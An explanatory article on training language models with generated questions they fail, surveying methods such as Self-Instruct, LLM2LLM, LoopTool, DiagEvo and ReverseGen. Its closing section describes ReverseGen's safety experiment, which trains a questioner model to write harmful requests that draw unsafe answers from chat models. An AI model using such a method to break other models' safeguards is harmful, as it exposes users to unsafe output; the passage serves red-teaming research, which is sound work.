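# Training a language model on generated questions that it gets wrong

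## What is a loop that keeps only the questions a model gets wrong?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from examples, and other language models now write a growing share of those examples. Questions are easy to generate this way, so the difficulty is in choosing which ones to train on. One simple method is a loop in which the model in training first tries to answer each question. The loop discards the questions the model answers correctly, trains it on those it gets wrong, and uses them to guide the writing of the next batch.

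Such a loop has two roles. The *questioner* writes new questions or tasks, and the *solver*, which the training is meant to improve, attempts them. Papers also call the questioner a proposer, challenger or teacher, and the solver a target or student. One model can play both roles. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026), for example, a small model writes the tasks, solves them and trains on the results over repeated rounds. The loop marks each attempt against a *reference answer*, which it treats as correct whatever its source. The *failure filter* keeps a question only if the solver's answer disagrees with the reference answer.

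One pass through these steps is a *round*:

1. Generate: the questioner writes a batch of questions.
2. Check validity: drop duplicates, and drop questions that are ambiguous, contradictory or short of information.
3. Attempt: the solver answers each remaining question, once or several times.
4. Mark: compare each attempt with the reference answer.
5. Filter: keep the questions with wrong answers and discard the rest.
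6. Obtain a target: for each kept question, find a correct answer to imitate or a rule for rewarding new attempts.
7. Train the solver on the kept questions, often mixed with other data.
8. Pass information about the failures to the questioner and go back to step 1.

Published systems arrange these steps differently. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes ReverseGen, a system that generates questions, marks the answers and updates the questioner for several rounds, then trains the solver only at the end. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) retrains the solver in every round, so each new batch of questions tests a slightly different model.

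### One round in numbers

In a hypothetical round on arithmetic word problems, the questioner writes 1,000 questions, and the validity check removes 100. The solver answers each of the remaining 900 once. The filter discards the 780 questions where the solver's answer matches the reference answer, which leaves 120 failures.

The loop now holds 120 questions, each with a wrong answer from the solver. Training the solver to repeat those answers would make it worse, so each question needs a correct answer or a reward before the solver can learn from it. Suppose a stronger model writes a full solution to each question, and in 15 cases its result differs from the reference answer. The designers drop those 15 because they cannot tell which answer is right. They train the solver on the other 105 questions and solutions, together with 400 ordinary word problems from an older collection.

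For the next round, the designers might put twenty of the failures into the questioner's prompt. If many of them involve converting units, the next batch will probably contain more unit conversions. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a more elaborate arrangement, in which the solver's failed attempts update a memory that only the questioner receives.

Rerunning this round would not produce the same 120 failures, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. The *pass rate* of a question is the share of repeated attempts that the solver gets right. If the pass rate is p, a filter based on one attempt keeps the question with probability 1 − p, and a filter that requires k wrong answers out of k keeps it with probability (1 − p)^k. A question that the solver gets right half the time has a 50% chance of being kept by a one-attempt filter, but only about a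 6% chance if four out of four answers must be wrong. ReverseGen removes this randomness by making the solver always pick its most probable next word. The marking is then repeatable, though a single fixed answer still shows little about how close the solver came to another one.

### Where the correct answer comes from

Sometimes the answer is set before the question is written. Kazoom and colleagues work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their questioner receives a passage and a label, such as "contradict", and writes a sentence to fit. If three judge models all agree with the label, it is used for both marking and training. In programming tasks, running the code can provide the answer. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* describes a loop of this type that keeps only programs that parse, run in an isolated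 environment and print a single line.

Other loops get the answer from a model. For knowledge questions, Li and colleagues took ReverseGen's training answers from gpt-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. For safety training, they took the answers from the solver itself, using specially written prompts. So a solver that fails a question with an ordinary prompt may still be able to answer it well with a different one.

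The way to get reference answers with the least effort is to take a vote among the model's own answers. A *pseudo-label* is a reference answer taken from a model's own output, usually the most common of several answers, and *self-consistency* is the share of attempts that agree with that most common answer. Suppose the solver answers a question ten times and gets 12 six times, 15 three times and 9 once. The pseudo-label is 12 and the self-consistency is 0.6. If the true answer is 15, the pass rate is 0.3, and training will push the solver towards the wrong number. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses R-Zero, a loop that uses pseudo-labels and keeps questions of middling self-consistency. Without an outside answer, such a loop can detect that the solver's answers disagree, but not whether they are wrong. The disagreement may also come from a faulty question,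 and the paper reports that R-Zero's filter raised the share of invalid questions in the training data.

### Two ways to train on a kept question

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce given answers to given questions. For each question, the training program needs a complete written answer. It adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each word of that answer more probable, given the question and the preceding words. The procedure doesn't use the solver's own attempts, so it works the same way whether the solver came close to the answer or had no idea.

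*GRPO*, short for group relative policy optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. The solver writes a group of answers to the same question (64 of them in that work), and each answer receives a score. The method then subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread:

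advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which an automatic checker gives 1 to an answer equivalent to the reference answer and 0 to any other. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody has to write out a solution, because the solver produces its own good examples and the checker only has to identify them.

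The training method affects which failures are useful. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question gives GRPO no training signal. Supervised fine-tuning can still use the question if someone or something can write a correct answer.

### Self-Instruct, the ancestor

Much of this method goes back to *Self-Instruct* (2022), in which Wang, Kordi and colleagues tried to teach GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to follow instructions without hiring people to write tens of thousands of them. They began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one worked example.

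At each step, their program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and put them into a prompt as examples. GPT-3 then continued the series with new instructions, a technique called few-shot prompting. It also labeled whether each new instruction was a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of possible answers. For most tasks, the model wrote an input first and then the output. For classification tasks, that order produced data skewed toward one answer. For example, when the task was to detect grammar errors, the model usually wrote grammatical sentences. For these tasks, it therefore wrote the answer first and then an input to match.

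The program then added a new instruction to the pool only if its word overlap with every existing instruction, measured from 0 to 1 by ROUGE-L, was below 0.7. It also discarded instructions that mentioned images or graphs, outputs that repeated the input, and instructions of implausible length. Instructions that passed could serve as examples for later prompts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the resulting set of about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 worked examples. GPT-3's score on a benchmark of 119 unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model trained with human-written data.

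One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 examples from the data and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the outputs were correct. When the team replaced the outputs with those of a better model and trained again, the result improved by 10%. So even in this early system, a shortage of correct answers limited how much the model could learn from the questions.

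In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 wrote the tasks and later learned from them, but no one graded its attempts to decide which tasks to keep. The similarity filter checks whether a task is new to the pool, not whether it is hard for the model.

*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), a descendant from Meta, shows how much that can matter. A model first wrote questions about computer science papers by ordinary prompting. A solver with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 0.68 on average, and one about a hundred times larger scored 0.70. Questions that barely separate the two leave the small solver little to learn. The team then added feedback, accepting a question only if the small solver did badly on it and the large one did well. Of the rounds that produced no acceptable question, 80% failed because the question was too easy. On the accepted questions,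 the small solver averaged 0.46 and the large one 0.77.

Filtering by failure avoids training on questions the solver can already answer. Under GRPO, those questions contribute nothing, because the advantages are all zero when the solver's eight answers are all right or all wrong. The filter saves only part of the effort, since the solver must still attempt the easy questions to identify them. Plain prompting can also produce questions that are too hard. When Kulikov and colleagues used legal documents, the small solver averaged only 0.16 and many of its attempts scored zero. A filter that selected only for failure would have kept most of those questions, including many that would give GRPO little training signal.

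### Earlier methods that concentrate on errors

Training on mistakes is an older idea than language models. Boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into one strong one, gives every training example a weight. *A Short Introduction to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) explains AdaBoost, a 1995 algorithm that raises the weight of each example the latest classifier got wrong and lowers the weight of the others. If the misclassified examples carry a fifth of the total weight, they carry half of it in the next round. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces a similar method in computer vision, hard example mining, to the face detectors of Sung and Poggio in the mid-1990s. Sung and Poggio trained a detector on faces and a small random set of backgrounds, ran it on more images, added its false alarms to the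 training set and trained it again. Active learning instead aims to reduce labelling costs by having the learner pick the unlabelled examples it is least certain about for a person to label. In one variant the learner makes up the examples itself, which makes it similar to a questioner.

People have also written the questions. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), paid writers saw a passage and a target label, then wrote sentences until a model misclassified one or they ran out of tries. Other people then checked the apparent errors. Over three rounds, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of the examples, but the checkers confirmed an error on only 9.5%. The training set also included examples that the model had got right. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public web platform that also covered question answering, sentiment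 and hate speech.

The main worry about such loops is that they keep flawed questions as well as hard ones, and these older methods had the same problem. Freund and Schapire observed that the examples AdaBoost weights most heavily are often mislabelled or ambiguous, and that a large number of them can harm the result. When a reference answer is wrong or a question has no determinate answer, the solver can be marked wrong without having made a mistake. In Adversarial NLI, human checkers rejected about half of the apparent errors, and many current loops have no human check.

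Even genuine failures are also an unrepresentative sample. The 120 in the invented round came from 900 valid questions, and they over-represent whatever the solver is bad at, such as unit conversion. A solver trained only on those would get no practice at the other kinds of problem it will be given in use. For this reason, the invented round added 400 ordinary problems, and Kazoom and colleagues mix their confirmed failures with the original training data.

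## How is the questioner shown what the solver failed at?

After a round, the questioner needs information about the questions the solver failed. ReverseGen provides it by training the questioner, which changes its weights. Putting the failures into the questioner's prompt as text takes less compute and leaves the weights unchanged. The text could contain one failed question and a request for another like it, perhaps with the solver's wrong answer or a similar question that the solver got right. Alternatively, a model could work out why the solver failed and give the questioner only the explanation.

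### Copying one failure at a time

Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2LLM*, ask for a variation on each failed question. They designed the method for people who want to specialise a small model but have few examples to train it on. Their solver is Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and their questioner is GPT-3.5, a more capable OpenAI model. The loop begins with a set of *seeds*, which are real questions with known answers:

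1. Fine-tune the solver on the training set, which at first contains only the seeds.
2. Test the solver on the seeds.
3. For each seed it gets wrong, have the questioner write one new question, with an answer, that tests the same idea in a different way.
4. Add the new examples to the training set and return to step 1, starting again from the original Llama-2-7B.

The solver has already trained on the seeds by the time of each test, so a failure here is a question it gets wrong even after training on the answer. Lee and colleagues ran ten rounds on five tasks, with different numbers of seeds:

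| Task | Seeds | Examples added | Accuracy with seeds only | Accuracy after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74 | 391 | 1.0% | 19.6% |
| GSM8K | 747 | 2,573 | 21.3% | 30.9% |
| GSM8K | 7,473 | 14,925 | 36.0% | 41.2% |
| CaseHOLD (court rulings) | 225 | 490 | 33.9% | 66.5% |
| CaseHOLD | 45,000 | 5,805 | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| SNIPS (voice commands) | 70 | 38 | 60.1% | 92.1% |
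| SNIPS | 140 | 91 | 85.4% | 93.9% |
| TREC (types of question) | 60 | 105 | 26.2% | 78.8% |
| TREC | 120 | 44 | 81.2% | 91.2% |
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 20 | 44 | 52.9% | 92.7% |
| SST-2 | 40 | 14 | 82.8% | 94.0% |

The gains are very large with a few dozen seeds and small with thousands. With few seeds, much of the gain would have come from almost any extra data. Lee and colleagues compared their loop with AugGPT, which has a language model reword every example, whether or not the solver fails it. With 100 GSM8K seeds, training on the seeds alone gave 1.6% accuracy. Adding about 500 examples raised this to 18.1% with AugGPT and 23.7% with the loop. On CaseHOLD, the loop beat AugGPT by only 1.1 points. Adding a similar number of real examples instead gave 19.9% on GSM8K, worse than the loop, but 89.2% on TREC, about ten points better than the loop.

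Retesting the solver seems to matter more than the first list of failures. When the questioner wrote all its examples after a single test, accuracy was 16.3% on GSM8K and 59.9% on CaseHOLD, below AugGPT on both. On GSM8K, the questioner wrote 490 examples at five per failure, so the solver must have failed 98 of the 100 seeds. This explains the GSM8K result, because the failure filter removed almost none of the seeds, and failures are only informative once the solver can answer some of the questions.

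Restarting from the original model in step 4 also helps. When Lee and colleagues continued training the previous round's solver instead, GSM8K accuracy was 14.7%, and the loop generated 230 examples rather than 471. They suspect overfitting. A solver that has trained on the same 100 seeds many times can get them right from memory, and the loop then finds few failures to expand.

The questioner writes variations only on seeds that the solver failed, never on its own questions. Lee and colleagues give two reasons. Some of GPT-3.5's examples contained logical errors, and a variation on a faulty example would probably be faulty too. The rule also limits how fast the training set grows. Suppose there are 100 seeds and the solver fails half of the questions in every round. If the questioner writes one variation on every failed question, the training set grows by half each round and reaches about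 5,800 examples after ten rounds. If it writes variations only on failed seeds, each round adds 50 examples and the total is 600. With n seeds and j rounds, the size is at least n(1 + p_min)^j without the rule and at most n(1 + j × p_max) with it, where p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest shares of questions that the solver fails in any round.

Lee and colleagues tested the rule with 100 seeds. On GSM8K, dropping the rule produced 4,302 new examples instead of 471, and accuracy fell from 23.8% to 18.3%. On CaseHOLD, accuracy fell by less than one point. They suggest that examples generated from other generated examples drift away from the original data, though the test can't separate the effect of drift from that of faulty examples.

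The quality of the questioner also matters. With 74 GSM8K seeds, accuracy was 11.8% when Llama-2-70B wrote the variations and 19.8% when GPT-4-Turbo did.

### Adding correct answers for comparison

A failed question alone doesn't show the questioner what the solver can already do. In *LLMs-as-Instructors*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether that information helps. Their questioner, a preview version of GPT-4, analyses the solver's errors before it writes new training data. In one version, it receives only the failed questions and the solver's wrong answers. In the other, it also receives, for each failed question, the three most similar questions that the solver answered correctly, so that it can look for how they differ from the failed one.

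Ying and colleagues ran three rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with up to 9,000 new examples per round. The solver's average over seven benchmarks rose from 45.4% to 55.0% with errors alone and to 55.1% with the comparison. AugGPT, with the same total of 27,000 examples, reached 52.6%. As with LLM2LLM, most of the gain came from having a strong model write more data, and a smaller part from aiming the data at errors. A single round on the stronger Llama-3-8B raised its average from 67.7% to 68.3% with errors alone and to 68.5% with the comparison.

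The two versions differ more on individual benchmarks. Showing the questioner only errors worked better on two of the three tasks that supplied the failures, by 2.2 points on GSM8K and 4.5 on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Showing it the comparison worked better on benchmarks that had supplied no failures, by an average of 1.7 points. Ying and colleagues conclude that the comparison produces data that generalises better. But nearly three quarters of that lead comes from HumanEval, another programming benchmark, where the comparison scored 43.3% and errors alone scored 38.4%, a difference of eight problems out of 164. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K questions, the two versions tied at 46.0%.

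Ying and colleagues also tried switching methods for the last round. Switching to errors alone raised the MBPP score by 1.9 points and lowered the HumanEval score by 0.6, while switching to the comparison changed every score by less than a point. Gains shrank over the three rounds regardless, and by the third, the solver forgot nearly as many GSM8K questions as it learned. On this evidence, showing the questioner correct answers does no harm but probably helps little.

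### Checking a failure before expanding it

In LLM2LLM, the solver's failures can be trusted because people wrote the seed questions and their answers. Failures are less reliable when a loop generates its own starting data, and a variation on a wrongly marked question would spread the mistake. *LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in tool use, where a model calls software by writing a function's name and the values to pass to it. Qwen3-32B both writes the tasks and later acts as judge. The solver is the smaller Qwen3-8B, which trains with GRPO.

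After each round, the solver attempts every task in its training set once, always choosing its most probable next word. When its call differs from the reference answer, the judge compares the two and gives one of four verdicts:

- The solver is wrong: the task counts as a verified failure and stays in the training set.
- The reference answer is wrong: the solver's call replaces it.
- Both are right: the task stays only if the solver was unsure of its answer.
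- Both are wrong: the loop discards the task.

The questioner then receives each verified failure and each corrected task, including the available functions, the conversation, the right call, the wrong call and the judge's account of the error. It writes four new tasks that keep a similar structure, such as the same dependence of one step on another, but change the user's goal or the setting. Rules and the judge check these tasks before they enter the next training set. Unlike LLM2LLM, this loop can expand failures on tasks it generated earlier, so it relies on the judge for the protection that LLM2LLM gets from its seed-only rule.

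The training set stays at 18,304 tasks, but its make-up changes:

| Round | Failed or corrected tasks | New tasks based on them | Tasks the solver was unsure of | Unused starting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18,304 |
| 2 | 1,919 | 6,566 | 4,187 | 5,632 |
| 3 | 3,386 | 8,066 | 4,036 | 2,816 |
| 4 | 3,731 | 8,169 | 4,996 | 1,408 |

By the fourth round, failed or corrected tasks and tasks derived from them made up 65% of the set. The solver's accuracy on BFCL-v3, a benchmark of function calls, rose from 66.3% before training to 74.9%. The larger model that wrote and judged the tasks scored 69.3%. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the starting data alone for the same number of steps, accuracy levelled off by the second round and fell after the third.

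They also removed parts of the loop to measure what each contributed. With the full loop, accuracy rose from 71.2% after the first round to 73.0% after the second. Without the judge, it reached only 71.3% in the second round. Replacing the new tasks with repeated copies of the failed ones reduced accuracy to 72.4% in the second round, and from 74.3% to 73.4% in the third. New variations therefore added 0.6 to 0.9 points over practising the original failures again, and having the judge check the failures added about 1.7 points.

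In one variant, Zhang and colleagues replaced the new tasks with tasks that the solver had got right with low confidence. The second round then reached 72.5%, slightly better than when they repeated the failed tasks. Questions that the solver nearly fails seem to be about as useful as questions it has failed, at least when the questions aren't rewritten.

### Summarising failures as patterns

All of these methods show the questioner one failure at a time, so they leave unstated any weakness that many failures share. To describe such weaknesses, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, collected 189 questions that GPT-4 had failed, from social media and earlier studies, and asked GPT-4 to summarise what the questions had in common. It produced 14 patterns.

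Chen and colleagues judged a pattern by whether it led to hard questions. GPT-4 used each pattern to write 40 new questions on four subjects and then tried to answer them. People commented on whether it had failed each one, and GPT-4 rewrote the pattern in light of the comments. After two rounds, the researchers had dropped the patterns for which more than half of the questions were too easy, and eight remained. The rewritten versions are much more specific. An early pattern about complicated sentences recommended multiple clauses and embedded phrases. The final version specifies grammatical relationships between words and includes examples and a warning against questions about facts.

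Combining the eight patterns with 30 subjects gave 2,400 questions. Chen and colleagues removed 565 that did not follow their pattern or had no single answer, and people wrote correct answers to the other 1,835. GPT-4 answered 44.96% of them correctly. Its accuracy was 68% on logic puzzles and paradoxes but only 9% on text manipulation, which includes operations on individual letters. Language models process text in chunks that are often whole words, so they have trouble with individual letters.

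So a written description can reliably produce questions the model gets wrong, at least when people help refine it. It's less clear whether training on those questions removes the weakness. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 500 of the questions and tested it on 1,000 others. Accuracy rose from 7.4% to 10.4%, a net gain of 30 questions, 25 of which came from one pattern: questions that assume something exists when it doesn't. In a second test, where the training and test questions covered different subjects, the model got 28 more questions right on that pattern but a net nine fewer across the other seven patterns.

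The test is limited because the fine-tuned model was much weaker than GPT-4, whose failures had defined the patterns, and because 500 questions leave only about 60 per pattern. Chen and colleagues accept that more data might help. Still, the one weakness that clearly improved is one the model can fix just by learning to doubt the question. A few dozen correct answers may do little to teach a skill such as counting letters.

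### Keeping a record of causes

Chen and colleagues wrote their patterns once and then built a fixed set of questions. When training runs in a loop, the solver keeps changing, so a description of its weaknesses goes out of date. *Learning What to Practice* presents DiagEvo, a system from September 2026 that updates its list of weaknesses after every round. It works on mathematics and takes each pseudo-label from 12 answers by the solver.

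DiagEvo keeps a question only if the self-consistency is between 0.25 and 0.75 and the leading answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. For example, if six of the 12 answers agree, DiagEvo keeps the question when the runner-up has three votes and drops it when the runner-up has four. The solver then makes eight new attempts at each remaining question and trains on them with GRPO, with a reward for matching the pseudo-label.

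An attempt that disagrees with the pseudo-label counts as a failure. A separate model, the *diagnostician*, receives the failed attempt and an earlier attempt that reached the majority answer. It looks for the first step where the two differ and describes the underlying weakness in 10 to 20 words, without details specific to the question. If the difference is only an arithmetic or copying error, it can omit the cause.

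One case involves the equation log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. Both attempts turn it into a quadratic and find x = 3 ± 2√3. Only one of them checks that x is greater than 5, which it must be for both logarithms to be defined, and rejects the smaller solution. The diagnostician records that the solver fails to check whether its solutions satisfy the original conditions.

The cause then goes into a memory. If the memory already contains a similar cause, the diagnostician decides whether the two are the same weakness by asking whether fixing one would also fix the other. If they match, the existing cause's count goes up by one. A new cause is placed in a group of related causes, such as the group about checking conditions after algebraic steps.

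Each cause is either *Active* or *Mastered*. The questioner aims new questions at Active causes. A cause becomes Mastered when the solver's average self-consistency on questions aimed at it reaches 0.70, and its count then resets to zero. If the same weakness appears in a later failure, the cause becomes Active again and the count restarts with the new failures.

The counts determine how many questions to aim at known weaknesses. The rest are free, meaning that the questioner's prompt doesn't mention the memory. The formula is:

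share of free questions = F₁ / (F₁ + F / k)

Here F is the total count over all Active causes, F₁ is its value after the first round, and k is a constant, set to 0.5. Suppose F₁ is 1,000. F equals F₁ going into the second round, so the free share in that round is 1,000 / (1,000 + 2,000), or one third. If the solver later masters many causes and F falls to 250, the free share rises to 1,000 / (1,000 + 500), or two thirds. DiagEvo divides the remaining, targeted questions among the causes in proportion to their counts. A cause with 50 of the 250 failures would get a fifth of the remaining third, or about 7% of all questions.

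When a related cause is already Mastered, the questioner has to combine the two in one question. For the missing check, it wrote a problem about the sum of a quantity and its reciprocal. The sum is at least 2 by a standard inequality, with equality only when the quantity is 1, but the problem's conditions rule out that value. The solver again has to check a condition, but in a problem with no logarithms. Over later rounds, self-consistency on questions aimed at this weakness rose from 48% to 66% and then 75%, and the cause became Mastered.

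But if most of the solver's answers share an error, a correct attempt counts as a failure, and the diagnostician has to explain what went wrong in it. The diagnostician's prompt includes a warning that the majority answer may be wrong, but the diagnostician has no other answer to use. A cause can also be marked Mastered because the solver makes the same mistake every time. Pseudo-labels become less accurate over rounds, and people who checked 200 questions from the fifth round found that a quarter of DiagEvo's pseudo-labels were wrong.

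With Qwen3-8B as the solver, DiagEvo raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 63.4% to 72.3%. R-Zero, which also relies on pseudo-labels but keeps no record of why the solver failed, reached 67.8%. DARC, a loop that uses outside documents, reached 71.1%. DiagEvo also raised the average on four general reasoning benchmarks from 33.2% to 38.8%, although all the training questions were mathematical. It used outside answers only in a set of 600 labelled questions for choosing its settings and the best round. Accuracy peaked in the fifth round and fell to 71.4% by the seventh.

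Removing or changing one part at a time gave these averages in mathematics:

| Version of DiagEvo | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.3% |
| Questioner's weights frozen | 68.5% |
| Free questions only, no memory | 69.5% |
| Targeted questions only | 70.1% |
| Causes never become Mastered | 70.1% |
| No check on the runner-up answer | 70.9% |
| No combined questions | 70.8% |
| Fixed mix, 30% free and 70% targeted | 71.2% |

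DiagEvo also trains its questioner with GRPO, rewarding questions with a self-consistency near 0.5 and penalising repetition. Freezing the questioner caused the largest loss, 3.8 points, while removing the memory caused a loss of 2.8. The memory's written record of causes clearly helps, but it was tested with a questioner that was also being trained, so the result doesn't show how much it would help one with fixed weights.

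The diagnostician can be small. The standard one has 4 billion parameters, and replacing it with a 235-billion-parameter model raised the mathematics score by one point. Diagnosing failures and maintaining the memory took 5.7% of the training time.

### Steering away from the hardest questions

The methods described so far treat every failure as a reason to write more questions like it. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives its questioner nearly the opposite instruction for the hardest questions. Its solver, a version of Qwen3-VL, answers questions about the layout of rooms shown in video, such as how large an object is or how far apart two objects are. The questioner is the same model with its weights frozen. It writes each question together with a short program that computes the answer from measurements of the room.

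The loop measures a question's difficulty by the average probability the solver gives to each piece of the correct answer during fine-tuning. It labels the question EASY if that average is above 0.9, HARD if it is below 0.1, and FRONTIER otherwise. In the next round, the questioner's prompt lists the earlier questions about the same room with their answers and labels. The prompt includes instructions to avoid questions that resemble the EASY ones, because the solver has mastered them, or the HARD ones, because they may be ambiguous, faulty or beyond the solver's ability.

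Zhao and colleagues have good reason to distrust very hard questions, because questions based on faulty data also tend to be hard for the solver. They found such questions when they generated them from room measurements alone. In one room, the measurements listed a dishwasher that never appeared in the video frames, so nobody could have worked out its length from the video. In another, the data counted two armchairs as sofas. Their own loop checks questions against the video to filter out these errors, but some presumably still get through.

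After four rounds, the 4-billion-parameter solver improved from 52.8% to 62.7% on VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions. In a comparison run, the prompt listed the earlier questions without difficulty labels and the solver reached 61.2%, so the labels account for about 1.5 of the 9.9 points.

This conflicts less with LLM2LLM than it seems to. A question counts as FRONTIER if the solver gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, so the questioner may write more like it even though the solver will often get it wrong. The two approaches disagree about questions that the solver has almost no chance of getting right. LLM2LLM expands those too, with answers that people wrote and supervised fine-tuning, which lets the solver learn from any correct answer. Zhao and colleagues also use supervised fine-tuning, so their caution rests mainly on doubts about the questions.

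### What do causes add to examples?

In principle, giving the questioner a description of why the solver failed has several advantages over giving it the failed question. One cause can cover failures on questions that look nothing alike, such as an equation with logarithms and one with square roots. The training loop can count how often each cause occurs and stop targeting those that disappear. The description also leaves out the surface details of the original question, which the questioner might otherwise copy. People can read the list of causes to see what the solver is bad at.

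A description can also be wrong or too vague to use, whereas a failed question is at least a concrete case. Chen and colleagues started with 14 patterns and kept only eight, even though people corrected the patterns. They had less success when they used Llama-3-70B instead of GPT-4 to look for patterns.

In *Learning from Generalization Patterns* (Song, Razdan and colleagues, 2025), a system called PaDA-Agent takes 50 questions that the solver got wrong in a validation set, which is held back from training. A larger model writes down the likely cause of each failure. The system groups similar causes, and the model turns each group into a description of the weakness and a plan for addressing it. The questioner applies these plans to ordinary training examples, so the validation questions never enter the training data. The system also writes some examples directly from training errors, and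 another model rejects poor ones.

With a solver of 1 billion parameters and equal amounts of new data, PaDA-Agent beat LLMs-as-Instructors in ten of 13 comparisons, tied in two and lost one. The gaps ranged from under a point to more than five. With 1,000 original examples, for instance, accuracy on GSM8K was 30.3% against 27.5%. But the use of causes is not the only difference between the systems. LLMs-as-Instructors also analyses errors before writing data, but it takes them from training questions, whereas PaDA-Agent takes them from held-back questions. Failures on held-back questions may be more informative however they are presented to the questioner, since a solver can get training questions right from memory.

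Song and colleagues also ran their system without the patterns. Accuracy fell from 39.0% to 35.2% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but only from 52.6% to 52.3% on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. Leaving out the examples written from individual training errors had a larger effect on ARC, a loss of 1.8 points, but a smaller one on HellaSwag. The complete system did best on both.

In DiagEvo's experiments without the memory, the average length of the questions grew from 46 to 169 words over the rounds as the questioner learned to make them harder. With the memory, length settled at about 73 words while difficulty still increased. Naming a weakness apparently lets the questioner make a question harder without making it longer. Showing it the failed questions might have the same effect, but the experiments compare the memory only with no information about past failures. A cleaner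 test would give one questioner the failed questions and another an explanation of why the solver failed them, using the same failures and the same amount of training data.

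## How is a questioner trained to make the solver fail?

A questioner that only reads about past failures keeps any tendency it has to write easy questions. Training can change that tendency by making the questioner more likely to write questions like those the solver failed. ReverseGen uses this kind of training. Li and colleagues tested it on safety, honesty and mathematics, each time comparing it with a run that skipped the training on failures.

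### ReverseGen's four stages

The questioner and solver are separate models, and the questioner can be smaller. The solver trains only at the end, so the questioner is trained against the same unchanged solver in every round.

1. **Warm-up.** Li and colleagues fine-tune the questioner on seed questions from the task. Each training example lists three seed questions and asks for a fourth, so the questioner learns to write more of the same kind.
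2. **Marking by the solver.** The questioner writes a large batch, 50,000 per round in the safety experiment. A program removes near-duplicates, and for honesty and mathematics gpt-4o-mini also removes invalid questions. The solver answers the rest, which sorts them into failed and solved.
3. **Preference training.** Li and colleagues pair failed questions with solved ones and train the questioner to favour the failed one in each pair. Stages 2 and 3 can then repeat with the updated questioner.
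4. **Fine-tuning the solver.** The final questioner writes a new set of questions, and the solver trains on them with suitable answers.

Stage 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that normally teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. Here the failed question takes the place of the preferred answer. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the average over all pairs of:

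loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(failed) / P₀(failed)) − log(P(solved) / P₀(solved)) ] )

P is the probability that the questioner now gives to a question, and P₀ is the probability given by a copy of the questioner frozen at the start of the round. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how closely the questioner stays to the frozen copy.

At the start of a round the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training then makes the failed question ten times more probable and the solved one ten times less probable. The bracket becomes about 4.6 and the loss falls to 0.49. A question's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so making each word of a 50-word question 5% more probable is enough for a tenfold increase.

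The loss depends only on which question in the pair the solver failed on, not on why the solver failed, whether the question was sensible or how much it resembles the others. ReverseGen leaves those three things to the filters in stage 2.

### Safety: more failures found, but not always new ones

In the safety experiment, a question is a harmful request, and the solver fails if it gives an unsafe answer. Meta's classifier Llama-Guard-2-8B labels which answers are unsafe. The seeds are 6,277 harmful requests from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Li and colleagues ran two questioners against two solvers. The table shows the share of requests that got an unsafe answer, and a novelty score that measures how far the requests differ from those in the questioner's training data.

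| Questioner and solver | Measure | Warm-up only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B against Vicuna-7b | Failure rate | 6.7% | 19.8% | 32.8% | 56.7% |
| | Novelty | 46.0 | 53.3 | 64.9 | 73.6 |
| Llama-2-7b against Vicuna-7b | Failure rate | 5.4% | 22.6% | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| | Novelty | 35.4 | 55.8 | 47.8 | 46.2 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B against Llama-2-7b-chat | Failure rate | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
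| | Novelty | 46.0 | 35.5 | 12.8 | 34.2 |
| Llama-2-7b against Llama-2-7b-chat | Failure rate | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 8.5% |
| | Novelty | 35.4 | 27.6 | 6.7 | 2.4 |

Preference training helps the questioners find failures. The same questioners, prompted with a few examples but not trained, produced failure rates of 1.6% or less against both solvers.

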